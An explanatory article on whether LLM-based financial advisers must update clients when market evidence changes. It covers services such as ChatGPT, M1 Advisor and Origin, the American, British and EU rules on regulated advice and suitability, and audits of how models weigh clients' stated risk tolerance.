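# Duties of LLM-based financial advisers to update clients when market evidence changes

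## AI systems that give investment advice, and who supervises them

An LLM-based financial adviser is a service that gives people investment recommendations using a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. The term covers any such service, whether or not the law treats it as an adviser. People ask these services whether to buy a share, how to split their savings, or whether to sell after a fall. A good answer depends on the client's needs and the state of the market that day, and the market keeps moving after the conversation ends. A human adviser may then have to call the client. Whether an AI service, or the firm behind it, must do something similar is partly a legal question. It is also partly an engineering question, because most of these systems produce nothing until somebody types a message.

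### Four arrangements

AI reaches investors in four main ways, which differ in who stands behind the recommendation and who can act on it.

The most widely used AI systems that give investment advice are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were not built specifically for finance. In May 2026, OpenAI began to let paying ChatGPT subscribers in the United States link their bank and investment accounts to the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot change anything in the accounts. OpenAI tells users that the chatbot does not replace professional financial advice. Anthropic introduced a similar feature for its chatbot, Claude, in November. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that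 this connection is also read-only, so Claude cannot move or invest money.

A registered investment adviser can also run an LLM service itself. M1, an investing platform in Chicago, launched M1 Advisor on 6 October 2026, and Cohen (2026), in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*, describes it in unusual detail. The models come from outside companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. M1 adds the client's live account data, an investment knowledge base and compliance rules on what the system can recommend, and it runs tests at each release. The advisory arm has 14 employees, none of whom writes or alters advice for a particular client or reviews accounts client by client. M1 nonetheless accepts a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the client's best interest, "whichever model is underneath", in the words of its chief executive, Brian Barnes. M1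 Advisor cannot place trades, so a recommendation takes effect only if the client acts on it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has a comparable service, and Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the short summary that American advisers must give retail clients, records its registration.

Robo-advisers, which predate LLMs, are automated services that assign and manage a portfolio by fixed rules, usually from a questionnaire. Some firms now use an LLM to handle the conversation with clients. Origin, an American personal-finance company, does roughly this, although its LLM also gives personal recommendations outside the managed portfolios. According to Warmer's *A complete list of active advisors currently associated with Origin Investment Advisory*, a profile on a data site, Origin's clients fill in risk questionnaires and a rules-based process constructs the portfolios. Origin manages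 some of these portfolios with discretion, meaning that it can trade without asking each time. Origin's *How We Built the First AI Financial Advisor with Full-Context Reasoning* explains that a router sorts each question and passes it to a specialised agent for spending, investing or planning. The LLM interprets the question, and conventional code does the arithmetic.

Finally, a human adviser may use an LLM that the client never sees, but the client still has a person to talk to. *eMoney platform preps AI assistant for CoPlanner tool* (Rogers, 2026) reports that eMoney Advisor, which makes planning software for advisers, was testing a chat assistant in autumn 2026 and expects to launch it in 2027. A rules-based tool works out recommendations from the client's facts, and the adviser uses the chat to ask it questions, such as what property the client owns. *AI Advisory Tools at Schwab and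 Vanguard Spare Advisors* (Blake, 2026) cites a May 2026 survey in which 82% of financial advisers used AI tools of some kind.

### Where a model's market information comes from

Some of the market information an LLM-based adviser uses comes from its training, which includes no prices, earnings reports or interest-rate decisions from after a certain date, called the cutoff. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, set a record on 22 June 2026 and was 35.5% lower by the end of November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). A model with a cutoff in late June that relied only on its training would describe chip shares as they were near their peak.

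Most services therefore add search and data feeds. Software fetches news, prices or account records and adds them to the user's question, and the model uses all of this to write its answer. Coinbase advertises real-time market information. M1 supplies the client's positions, cash and cost basis (what the client originally paid). The answer can be as current as the feed, provided that the software runs the search and the search returns something relevant. Account data show that the client's holdings have fallen but not why, and a run of falling prices does not show what has happened to earnings or the economy, as Ehsan remarks of the chip index.

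The last ingredient is memory of past conversations. ChatGPT can save what OpenAI calls financial memories and use them in later conversations, and the user can view or delete them. OpenAI's examples are all facts about the user, such as a plan to buy a car or a loan from parents. To revise its advice, a service also needs a record of what it recommended, when, and on what evidence. The chat history may contain all of this, but somebody still has to write the software to search it.

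None of this guarantees a correct answer. Cohen reports that Saturn, a company that sells technology to advisers, found that mainstream models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. OpenAI's own benchmark, developed with more than 50 finance professionals, gave the default model in ChatGPT's finance feature 79 points out of 100. The two figures are hard to compare, and each company has a commercial interest in its results. Both tests also assess answers only at the time they are given, so a service could score full marks even if every client was left with advice that had since become outdated.

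### Why a chat system is silent until someone asks

An LLM runs when it receives input and stops once it has produced a reply. The input combines the client's message with the earlier conversation and any data the software has fetched. If the market drops the next morning, the previous day's reply stays unchanged in the chat history. Linking accounts does not by itself change this. ChatGPT's finance page, for example, shows up-to-date portfolio performance, but the client has to open it.

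Updating a client requires software that an ordinary chat lacks. The software has to store the advice and the reasons for it, monitor prices and news, and determine whether an event is relevant to what that client was told. It then has to run the model again and send the client a message, for example by email or phone notification. None of these steps requires unusual technology, since a scheduled program can start a model as easily as a user can. But a firm has to decide to build the system and pay to run it for every client.

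Origin's *Introducing AI Advisor Your Personal Financial Guide* describes a service that goes part of the way toward updating clients when market evidence changes. Until recently the service only answered questions. It now runs dozens of checks across the client's finances, from cash flow and credit to investments and retirement, and suggests actions with its reasoning. Origin describes these as checks on the client's financial picture. Revisiting an old recommendation because the market has moved is a narrower and harder task, since the software must first find the recommendation and then work out what it depended on.

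Rules-based portfolio management has long included automatic adjustments. When price changes push a portfolio away from its recommended target, many robo-advisers rebalance it without the client having to ask. But rebalancing does not reassess whether that target still suits the client.

Firms also use "monitoring" to mean quality control on the system's answers. Barnes told Cohen that M1 scores its models for accuracy, suitability and compliance at every release and keeps monitoring them once they are live. These checks could work perfectly while one client's holdings collapsed. Barnes also said that M1 is responsible if its advice was wrong because it failed the client, whereas "'The investment went down' is investing." This distinction does not clearly settle whether M1 is responsible when M1 Advisor's advice was right at the time but events overtook it and nobody told the client.

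### Supervisors

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) registers and examines investment advisers, except for most smaller ones, which the states regulate. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body overseen by the SEC, writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers. One company can be subject to both. For example, M1's advisory arm is registered with the SEC, while its brokerage paid $850,000 in March 2024 after FINRA found violations in its use of social-media influencers.

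The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises financial firms in the United Kingdom and polices how they treat customers. In the European Union, national authorities such as Germany's BaFin supervise investment firms from day to day, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issues guidelines and tries to keep their supervision consistent. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) licenses and supervises firms that give financial advice in Australia.

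### How many people ask, and what protection they expect

OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. That figure includes questions about budgeting and general planning, so the number who ask about investments must be smaller, but OpenAI does not give it. Registered services are far smaller. M1's advisory arm reported $1.48 billion across 11,400 accounts on 1 October 2026, or about $130,000 an account.

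Surveys give a better estimate of how many investors use AI, though the results vary with the question asked. The asset manager Fidelity International found that 23% of UK retail investors use generative AI to support investment decisions, according to International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*. The figure was 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among those over 55. A larger share of investors, 40%, used professional advisers.

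The FCA found much heavier use of AI in a younger, more narrowly selected group. On 24 July 2026 it surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Trust in AI tools was 56%, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social-media influencers.

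These investors were often wrong about how they were protected. In the survey, 44% thought that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, although the FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, and 32% expected compensation from the UK's financial compensation scheme or its ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. Some 38% thought it acceptable to make an investment decision based on AI output alone, though fewer may actually do so. The sample was small and came from an online survey platform, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The investors were better informed about accuracy, since 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% saw the need to check its sources. An investor who wrongly assumes that a regulated adviser is involved may also assume that someone will contact them if circumstances change, though the FCA's published results do not cover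 that belief.

### A client with chip shares

The example used throughout is a client who has $100,000 and needs it in 18 months to buy a house. The client holds $60,000 of it in chip shares and is sure that AI shares will keep rising. According to Barnes, wealth managers often require at least $1 million, so many would turn this client away, and the client is likely to ask an AI service instead.

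Four terms describe the client's position:

- Asset allocation is the division of a person's money among kinds of investment, here 60% in chip shares and 40% in everything else.
- Volatility is the size of the swings in an investment's price over a given period.
- Risk tolerance is how much risk a client is willing to take.
- Risk capacity is how much loss the client can afford.

This client's risk tolerance appears high, but their capacity for loss is low because the house purchase leaves little time to recover. Their conviction about AI shares is a belief about what prices will do, which is separate from both tolerance and capacity and, unlike a goal, can be wrong.

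Chip shares then lose a quarter of their value. This closely follows the real market, where the PHLX index fell 15.36% in October 2026 and 11.70% in November, which Ehsan calculates as 25.26% over the two months. The client's $60,000 in chip shares becomes $45,000. If the other $40,000 is unchanged, the portfolio is worth $85,000, a fall of 15%, and more than half of that loss had happened by the end of October. Chip shares would have to rise by a third for the client to recover the loss. A program that rebalanced to the original 60% would now buy another $6,000 of them.

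The example assumes the client's shares moved with the index, but real holdings may not. In November, Nvidia lost 25.45% and Broadcom lost 0.55%.

The market evidence was also mixed, though the date of the house purchase had not changed. The index had not fallen by more than 10% in two successive months since 2008, but at the end of November it was still up 33% on the year, which a client who believed in AI shares could cite. No second bad month had followed the 20.6% fall in July. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* that the index climbed back above 10,000 in the first days of December and then lost 6.4% the next day.

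## When an AI system's answer counts as regulated advice

Whether anyone had to contact the client with the chip shares depends first on whether the service gave regulated advice. A firm must be registered or authorised by a financial regulator to give such advice as a business, unless an exemption applies. Suitability rules and duties to monitor apply to regulated advice. A company that gives only general information usually has no statutory duty to revise it, although contract and consumer-protection law still apply.

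The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union draw the boundary in different places. Three cases help to locate it:

- A general explanation: a chatbot explains how the chip industry works and why its shares swing so much.
- A hold reply: the client lists the shares and mentions the house purchase in 18 months, and the chatbot replies that the client should hold.
- A weekly commentary: the chatbot remembers the client's portfolio and comments on it every week.

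### The American test

Section 202(a)(11) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as a person who, for compensation, engages in the business of advising others about the value of securities or about buying or selling them. In Release IA-1092, issued in 1987, the SEC's staff interpreted each element of this definition broadly. The advice need not concern a specific security. Compensation can be any economic benefit, so the client need not pay a separate fee for the advice. A company with a different main business can still be in the business of advising if it gives specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions.

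On that reading, a company whose chatbot regularly tells paying subscribers which shares to hold looks much like an investment adviser. The company can argue that subscribers pay for a general-purpose tool and that it has advised nobody. The 1987 release predates such tools and does not settle the question.

The Act also excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exclusion is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). In 1981, the SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm because Lowe had been convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's funds. Lowe kept publishing newsletters that recommended buying, selling or holding particular investments, and the SEC sued to stop the publication.

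The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. Justice Stevens, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that a publication is bona fide if it offers disinterested commentary rather than promotion. Its circulation is general and regular if the publisher offers it to the public on a regular schedule and does not time it to market events. Naming particular shares did not make the newsletters personal, because Lowe did not offer "individualized advice attuned to any specific portfolio or to any client's particular needs".

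Of the three cases, the general explanation is the closest to Lowe's newsletter, but the resemblance is loose because a chatbot writes each reply for one reader and has no publication schedule. The exclusion is unlikely to protect the hold reply or the weekly commentary, since both are tailored to a specific portfolio. The commentary's weekly schedule does not help, because regular circulation matters only if the content is impersonal. The timing condition is a problem for chatbots that update their users, because an alert prompted by a sudden fall in chip shares resembles Lowe's newsletter less than a column that appears every Friday, even if both are impersonal.

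American regulators have mostly applied these old tests to new software. The SEC's 2017 guidance on robo-advisers indicated that the fiduciary duties of investment advisers also applied to automated programs, as Jack Solowey notes in *AI will revolutionise financial advice*. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal for special rules on firms' use of predictive data analytics. FINRA told broker-dealers in Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. But FINRA has authority only over its members, and a typical chatbot company is not one.

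State regulators generally use definitions close to the federal one. A small adviser that would otherwise register with a state can register with the SEC if it works only through a website or app. Under this rule, which the SEC tightened in 2024, software must generate the advice from personal information that each client supplies. That description fits an LLM-based adviser well.

In practice, companies largely decide for themselves whether to treat their services as regulated advice. M1 and Coinbase registered their advisory arms, whereas OpenAI offers ChatGPT's finance feature with a disclaimer. A disclaimer may affect what users expect, but it cannot by itself take a service outside the Act, because the statutory definition depends on what a company does and how it is paid.

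### The British and European tests

In the UK, article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order 2001 covers advice to an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. A company that gives such advice in the UK "by way of business" needs FCA authorisation unless an exemption applies. In *The Mills Review*, a study for the FCA on AI in retail finance, Mills (2026) explains "by way of business" as meaning continuously and for commercial purposes.

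Mills describes regulated advice as personal recommendations based on individual circumstances. Article 53 is broader because it does not require the advice to be personal. Mills's description is right for most firms that the FCA already authorises, because since January 2018 they have needed permission to advise only when they make personal recommendations. That change does not apply to a chatbot company with no authorisation. If its chatbot told a user that Nvidia was worth holding, the reply could fall within article 53 even though the chatbot had no information about the user.

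Targeted support, a newer British category, lies between general guidance and full personal advice. It lets firms make recommendations on pensions and investments to groups of consumers with common characteristics. Only firms with FCA permission can offer it. A firm might define a group of people who hold most of their savings in shares and need the money within two years, then suggest what would suit that group. The client with the chip shares would get a recommendation, but no one would have weighed that client's whole position. Regulated firms complained to Mills that they cannot personalise their help further, while unregulated AI platforms can have a similar influence on consumers without the same obligations.

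EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments, whether the client asks for it or the firm volunteers it. Under Article 9 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a recommendation is personal if the firm addresses it to a person as an investor, either presents it as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances, and recommends a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not count.

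Because the definition includes the phrase "present it as suitable", a language model's reply can meet it by describing holding as right for someone in the client's position, even if the model took no real account of the house purchase.

The general explanation falls outside both the British and EU definitions as long as it discusses the industry and does not assess particular shares. The hold reply falls within both if it refers to shares the client has named, because both definitions expressly include holding. Advice to keep some exposure to chips would be harder to classify.

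Whether the weekly commentary counts as advice depends on its wording. "Your portfolio fell 8%, mostly because of Nvidia" is information, while "You don't need to change anything" is advice to hold. Many comments would fall between the two, and under the FCA's perimeter guidance, information can become advice when the circumstances give it the force of a recommendation. A client who reads every Friday that the portfolio has fallen, but never sees a suggestion to act, may reasonably take this as a recommendation to hold.

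### What the Mills Review found and recommended

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and a comparison of approaches in other countries.

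Mills sorts AI systems by what the human still does. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator works alongside it. At the next level, consultant, the AI recommends and the human decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer watches while the AI acts within agreed limits.

The general explanation belongs near the start of this scale, where Mills finds the line between advice and guidance clear. The hold reply belongs at the consultant level, where personalised recommendations "may blur the boundary". Mills associates continuous, adaptive recommendations with the approver level and calls that a pressure point. The weekly commentary is also continuous, even if the service cannot prepare a trade, so it does not fit neatly on the scale.

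The review concluded overall that the regulatory framework "remains sound", but it is not quite consistent about the level at which the framework comes under strain. Its recommendations chapter describes existing regulatory levers as effective up to and including the consultant level, but its table already shows an emerging pressure point at that level for the regulatory perimeter, the line around activities that need FCA authorisation. The table seems more accurate for investment advice, because a person who follows an AI's recommendation to hold can lose money even if the AI never touches the account.

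The most relevant of Mills's seven priority recommendations concerns the perimeter. Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing, within three to six months of publication (early January 2027 at the latest), how people use general-purpose LLMs for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers on the review would examine how the advice boundary works in conversation and how the business test applies to general-purpose tools. The FCA would then choose between amending its guidance, recommending a change to the government and keeping the current approach.

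The other recommendations cover:

- coordination between regulators
- monitoring of more autonomous AI
- a larger FCA AI Lab
- foundations for AI agents that act for consumers
- AI-enabled supervision
- a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability.

Mills did not recommend bringing general-purpose chatbots inside the regulatory perimeter now. He also did not propose letting firms use AI to tailor targeted support to individuals, though the FCA might reconsider this once AI is more capable and the risk of error is lower. He suggested that, in the longer term, the FCA should consider asking the government for more powers, including direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime. This regime lets the Treasury bring particular activities under regulation without requiring full authorisation. Mills did not work out a proposal for applying such a regime to chatbots,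 but it might suit them because rules could cover a narrow activity, such as commenting on a user's linked portfolio, without covering the rest of the product.

### The FCA's response

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, warned in a speech on 19 October 2026 that AI can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (*Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, 2026; quoted in Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). She asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate. She said the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear (Professional Adviser, *FCA*, 2026).

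Three days later the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, went further and ruled out advocating legislative change on AI, as Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports. This is in tension with the Mills Review, which wanted the FCA to consider three outcomes, including a recommendation to the government. Such a recommendation would normally lead to legislation, because the Treasury defines the perimeter. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA is working six of the review's seven recommendations into its current activities, but it does not identify the seventh, so it is unclear whether the perimeter review is among the six.

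The FCA set no deadline for the disclaimers. A good disclaimer might warn the client with the chip shares in September that the chatbot is not a regulated adviser, but it would not alert the client in November that the earlier answer was out of date.

In late November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that build AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. Technology companies must assess whether a product includes regulated activities such as financial advice, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), and the assessment may need to change as they extend the product. For example, a company whose chatbot starts with general explanations, then adds memory, then linked accounts and then a weekly message could cross the boundary into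 regulated advice without launching anything it would call an advice service.

### Do general-purpose chatbots already give regulated advice?

The FCA maintains that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, though tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it (International Adviser, *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*). Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal, disputes the exclusion of general-purpose chatbots in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He notes that the FCA concedes that consumers increasingly use general-purpose AI to make investment decisions and that its output can be misleading, inaccurate or outdated. To test the FCA's position, his team asked several widely available models for specific financial advice.

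Fatchett accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". Under the Regulated Activities Order, an argument from a chatbot's reply to a breach of the perimeter needs four premises:

1. The company gives the advice. Software has no legal personality, as Mills notes from the work of the Law Commission, so either the company is the adviser or nobody is. The company can object that no employee chose the words or read them. But nobody at M1 writes M1 Advisor's replies either, and M1 accepts responsibility for them.
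2. The reply is advice on the merits of a particular investment. The hold reply would qualify if it named the client's shares. A balanced list of reasons for and against holding might not. This premise depends on what the models actually write, so asking them is a sensible way to test it.
3. The company gives the advice by way of business. Subscriptions make the service commercial, and millions of conversations make it continuous. A company could still argue that its business is selling a general tool, of which investment advice is an incidental use. Mills lists this among the questions that the FCA should examine, which suggests that the answer is less settled than the FCA's public statements imply.
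4. No exemption applies. Article 54 exempts periodicals and regularly updated information services whose principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to trade. A chatbot company might claim to run such a service, though a private reply to one person is an odd kind of publication. Article 72 may be more useful to American companies, since it exempts some advice from overseas firms to people who approached them. It is unavailable to a company that carries on the activity from a permanent place of business in the UK.

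The FCA's public position is based on a tool's purpose, while article 53 is mainly about what the adviser tells the investor. The FCA's view is defensible because purpose can still matter through the business test and the article 54 exemption. It is much easier to defend for the general explanation than for the hold reply, and hardest to defend for a weekly commentary on a portfolio that the company invited the user to connect. Fatchett's claim of an "obvious" breach is therefore too strong for chatbots as a class, but so is the claim that they are all unregulated. A court would have to consider the particular product and exchange, and the FCA's opinion would not bind it.

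### Agency law as an alternative

Solowey proposes starting instead from the common law of agency, the centuries-old, judge-made law about the duties people owe when they act on one another's behalf. He argues that it can adapt to changing technology better than comprehensive new AI rules, partly because courts have long used it to allocate responsibility and remedy breaches.

Agency law is especially attractive to a client whose advice is out of date. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, an agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the agent knows the principal, here the client, would want. This duty does not depend on whether a chip share is a security or on how the client pays. A service that had agreed to look after the client's house deposit could therefore have a duty to warn the client about the October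 fall.

An agency relationship is hard to establish because both sides must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A single answer to a question hardly amounts to such an agreement, and a chatbot company can draft its terms to deny one. The weekly commentary comes closer, particularly if the company has promised to watch the portfolio. The *Restatement* also treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, incapable of being an agent, so the company would have to be the agent. That again raises the first premise of the dispute over chatbots.

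Who bears the duty matters because a duty has little force if the adviser faces no penalty for breaking it. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) cites an MIT expert who sees the lack of a fiduciary duty as a structural limitation of AI advice, since the model optimises for a plausible answer rather than the client's financial outcome. Declaring the model a fiduciary would not fix this, because a model has no licence to lose and no money to compensate a client. M1 has both, so a client or regulator can pursue it if it breaks its promise to act as a fiduciary.

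## Suitability: fitting advice to the client

Suitability requires that a recommendation fit the client's goals, finances, knowledge and attitude to risk. An adviser has to know the product, know the client, and have reasonable grounds for thinking that the two match. For the client with $60,000 in chip shares, the adviser has to know how far such shares can fall in a few months and know about the house purchase. Advice to hold all the shares is unsuitable, even if everything the adviser says about the chip industry is accurate, because a fall could leave the client short when the house payment is due.

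### The rules in the United States, the EU and the UK

The traditional American rule for broker-dealers is FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. A firm must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits at least some investors, that it suits the customer receiving it, and that a series of trades is not excessive when taken together. The customer's investment profile includes age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, risk tolerance and liquidity needs, meaning how soon the customer may have to turn investments into cash. The rule also covers explicit recommendations to hold.

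In June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest replaced Rule 2111 for recommendations to ordinary consumers. It keeps the same basic parts but requires the recommendation to be in the customer's best interest. According to the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, which has no legal force, a firm should also compare the investment with reasonably available alternatives. For a client who plans to buy a house in 18 months, these would include savings accounts and short-term government bonds. If none of the investments the firm offers is in the client's best interest, it should not recommend any of them. Investment advisers such as M1's advisory arm owe a fiduciary duty instead, though the SEC's staff believe the two standards generally produce similar results for retail investors.

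The EU's rules come from MiFID II, its main directive on investment services. Firms must assess the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). The client must also be able to understand the risks of the recommended transaction. This is stricter than in the United States, where experience is one factor in a longer list.

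American and European regulators differ most on how far a firm can trust what clients say about themselves. FINRA lets a broker generally rely on a customer's answers unless there are "red flags". ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) warn firms against undue reliance on self-assessment. A firm should ask how large a loss the client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. FINRA also defines risk tolerance as "ability and willingness" to lose money, while MiFID II treats the two separately. For the client with the chip shares, a single rating would hide the gap between ability and willingness.

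Both regulators expect firms to resolve contradictions. A high appetite for risk combined with a plan to buy a house in 18 months is a clear example. ESMA names property purchases among the commitments a firm should ask about.

The EU rules will probably stay as they are for some time. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament unexpectedly voted down a package of new protections for retail investors, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported in *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*. Most of the changes would not have applied until about 2029 anyway, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*.

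The UK kept the MiFID II test when it left the EU, and the FCA's version is in chapter 9A of its Conduct of Business Sourcebook. British advisers therefore assess the same three things about a client, although ESMA's 2023 guidelines do not bind them. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers.

### What an automated system has to do

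None of these regimes sets a lower standard for software, and an American broker-dealer cannot disclaim its suitability duties. The SEC's staff think an adviser without enough information about a client should generally decline to advise until the client supplies it. A registered service that told a client to hold before finding out when they needed the money would therefore be going against this guidance. FINRA also tells brokers not to make assumptions about facts a customer declines to give, so a model should not assume a typical time horizon.

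A broker can break Rule 2111 by failing to understand a product, even if the recommendation suits some investors. It is unclear how this applies when no employee reviews individual recommendations. Presumably a firm would have to show its understanding through the way it builds and tests the system, but the rule does not specify how.

ESMA's guidelines are more specific. They define robo-advice as advice or portfolio management through any automated or semi-automated system that clients use directly, which is broad enough to include an LLM-based adviser. The firm must tell clients:

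- how far humans are involved, and whether the client can ask for one
- that the client's answers directly affect what the system recommends
- what information the system uses, such as a questionnaire or linked accounts
- how and when the firm will update the client's information.

The system should also alert the client to inconsistent answers or flag them for the firm. ESMA thinks clients may be more likely to overestimate their knowledge when they deal with software, so it wants questions that test what they know. A firm should not suggest that the client decides whether an investment is suitable.

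ESMA wrote much of this guidance with questionnaires in mind. An LLM can follow up on a strange answer more easily than a fixed form, but it can also react to differences in wording that should not matter. ESMA expects firms to assess client information consistently however they collect it, so two clients who give the same facts in different words should get the same assessment.

The British rules carry over an EU provision on automated and semi-automated advice. Under that provision, using such a system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

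### Preferences and market views

The client with the chip shares has said that they need the money in 18 months to buy a house, that they are willing to take risks, and that AI shares will keep rising. The house purchase is a goal and the willingness to take risks is a preference. The client decides both, so an adviser can point out that they conflict but cannot tell the client that either is incorrect. The statement about AI shares is a market view, a belief about what a market or security will do, and it can be false. An adviser can tell a market view from a preference by asking whether market events could prove the statement wrong.

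FINRA's list of profile factors does not mention market views, but it ends with any other information that the customer discloses. A broker therefore has to consider what the customer believes, but need not accept it. The SEC's staff treat an investment's likely performance in different market conditions as part of understanding the product, which is the adviser's job. A client may have useful evidence about chip shares, and the adviser should weigh it like any other evidence, but should not count the client's confidence as evidence.

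The distinction matters most when the market moves. After chip shares lost a quarter of their value, the client still wanted the house and may have been just as willing to take risks. The fall was evidence only against the market view. A service that had stored both "believes in AI shares" and "is buying a house" as facts about the client would have had no reason to re-examine the belief.

Suitability rules restrict what an adviser recommends, but clients can still act on their own views and keep every share.

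A statement such as "I want to hold chip shares because I enjoy it" is harder to classify. It is a preference, and a fall in prices does not refute it. EU law already accommodates one such preference, the wish to invest sustainably. ESMA tells firms to ask clients, neutrally, what proportion of their portfolio they want to invest that way. No rule mentions enjoyment, but an adviser could similarly ask how many chip shares the client needs to own to enjoy them. A holding of $5,000 would have lost $1,250 in the autumn fall, whereas the client's $60,000 lost $15,000. The client's enjoyment is a reason to hold some chip shares, but the house purchase limits how many.

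A client who wants to hold the shares "because they cannot fall" is mistaken. The mistake also makes the client's other answers less reliable, because someone who thinks losses are impossible has not agreed to bear them by choosing a high risk rating. Under MiFID II, this client does not understand the risks well enough for the recommendation to be suitable. The adviser should correct the mistake, explain that a 25% fall would reduce $60,000 to $45,000, and then ask again how much the client would accept losing. If the figure is still high, the client is willing to take the risk but may still be unable to afford the loss.

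The client's actual belief, that AI shares will keep rising, is harder to deal with because nobody can disprove it when the advice is given. The adviser only needs to treat the forecast as uncertain and work out what happens to the house purchase if it is wrong.

The most awkward case is a client whose stated risk tolerance rises only because prices have risen. Suppose the client chose "average" risk in January and "substantial" risk in June, near the peak, and nothing else had changed. Investors tend to overstate their tolerance in rising markets and understate it after losses, as Ross and Lo note in *One Size Fits None* (2026). The June answer could mean that the client is now willing to lose more, or that gains have made losses easier to afford. It could also mean that the client no longer expects to lose, in which case the answer reflects a view of the market even though it looks like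 a risk preference.

Asking about a specific loss helps to distinguish a change in the client's willingness to take risk from a change in their market forecast. If the client would have accepted a $5,000 loss from the house fund in January and gives the same figure in June, their willingness has not changed. ESMA's guidelines address the related problem of firms encouraging clients to change their profiles so that an unsuitable product appears suitable. One safeguard they suggest is checking for profile changes made shortly before a recommended investment, which could also catch changes driven by a rally. Similarly, a client who wants no risk at all after a crash may have discovered how much they dislike losses, or may just be predicting another fall.

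### How much weight models give to stated risk tolerance

It is hard to tell from a model's replies whether it has taken a client's circumstances into account. In *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, an early paper on the subject, Caspi, Felber and Gillis thought that the complexity of LLMs would make it almost impossible to prove whether one complied with the rules. Two audits from 2026 avoid part of this problem by changing the client's details and measuring how the recommendation changes.

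Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients who differed in characteristics such as age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline and risk tolerance. They varied these almost independently to separate their effects. Four OpenAI models then built a portfolio for each client from a menu of 20 products, once without tools and once when required to search the web. For each type of investment, Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the LLM's allocation from the client's characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

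Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models, and less in GPT-5.4, which spread the weight more evenly. The shares for equities (company shares and share funds) were:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

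Income had little effect, and age and timeline were secondary. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", where a decision that should depend on many factors depends on only one or two.

Web search helped only in part. It cut the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocations from 82.4% to 42.1%, but raised it in GPT-5.4 Mini's equity allocations. Portfolios became more diversified with search, but those from the three GPT-5.4 models also became more alike across clients. The models used search for none of the profiles when it was merely available, for 0.7% when the instructions encouraged it, and for 99.9% when the instructions required it. So a service that gives its model a search tool cannot assume that the model will look up recent market news.

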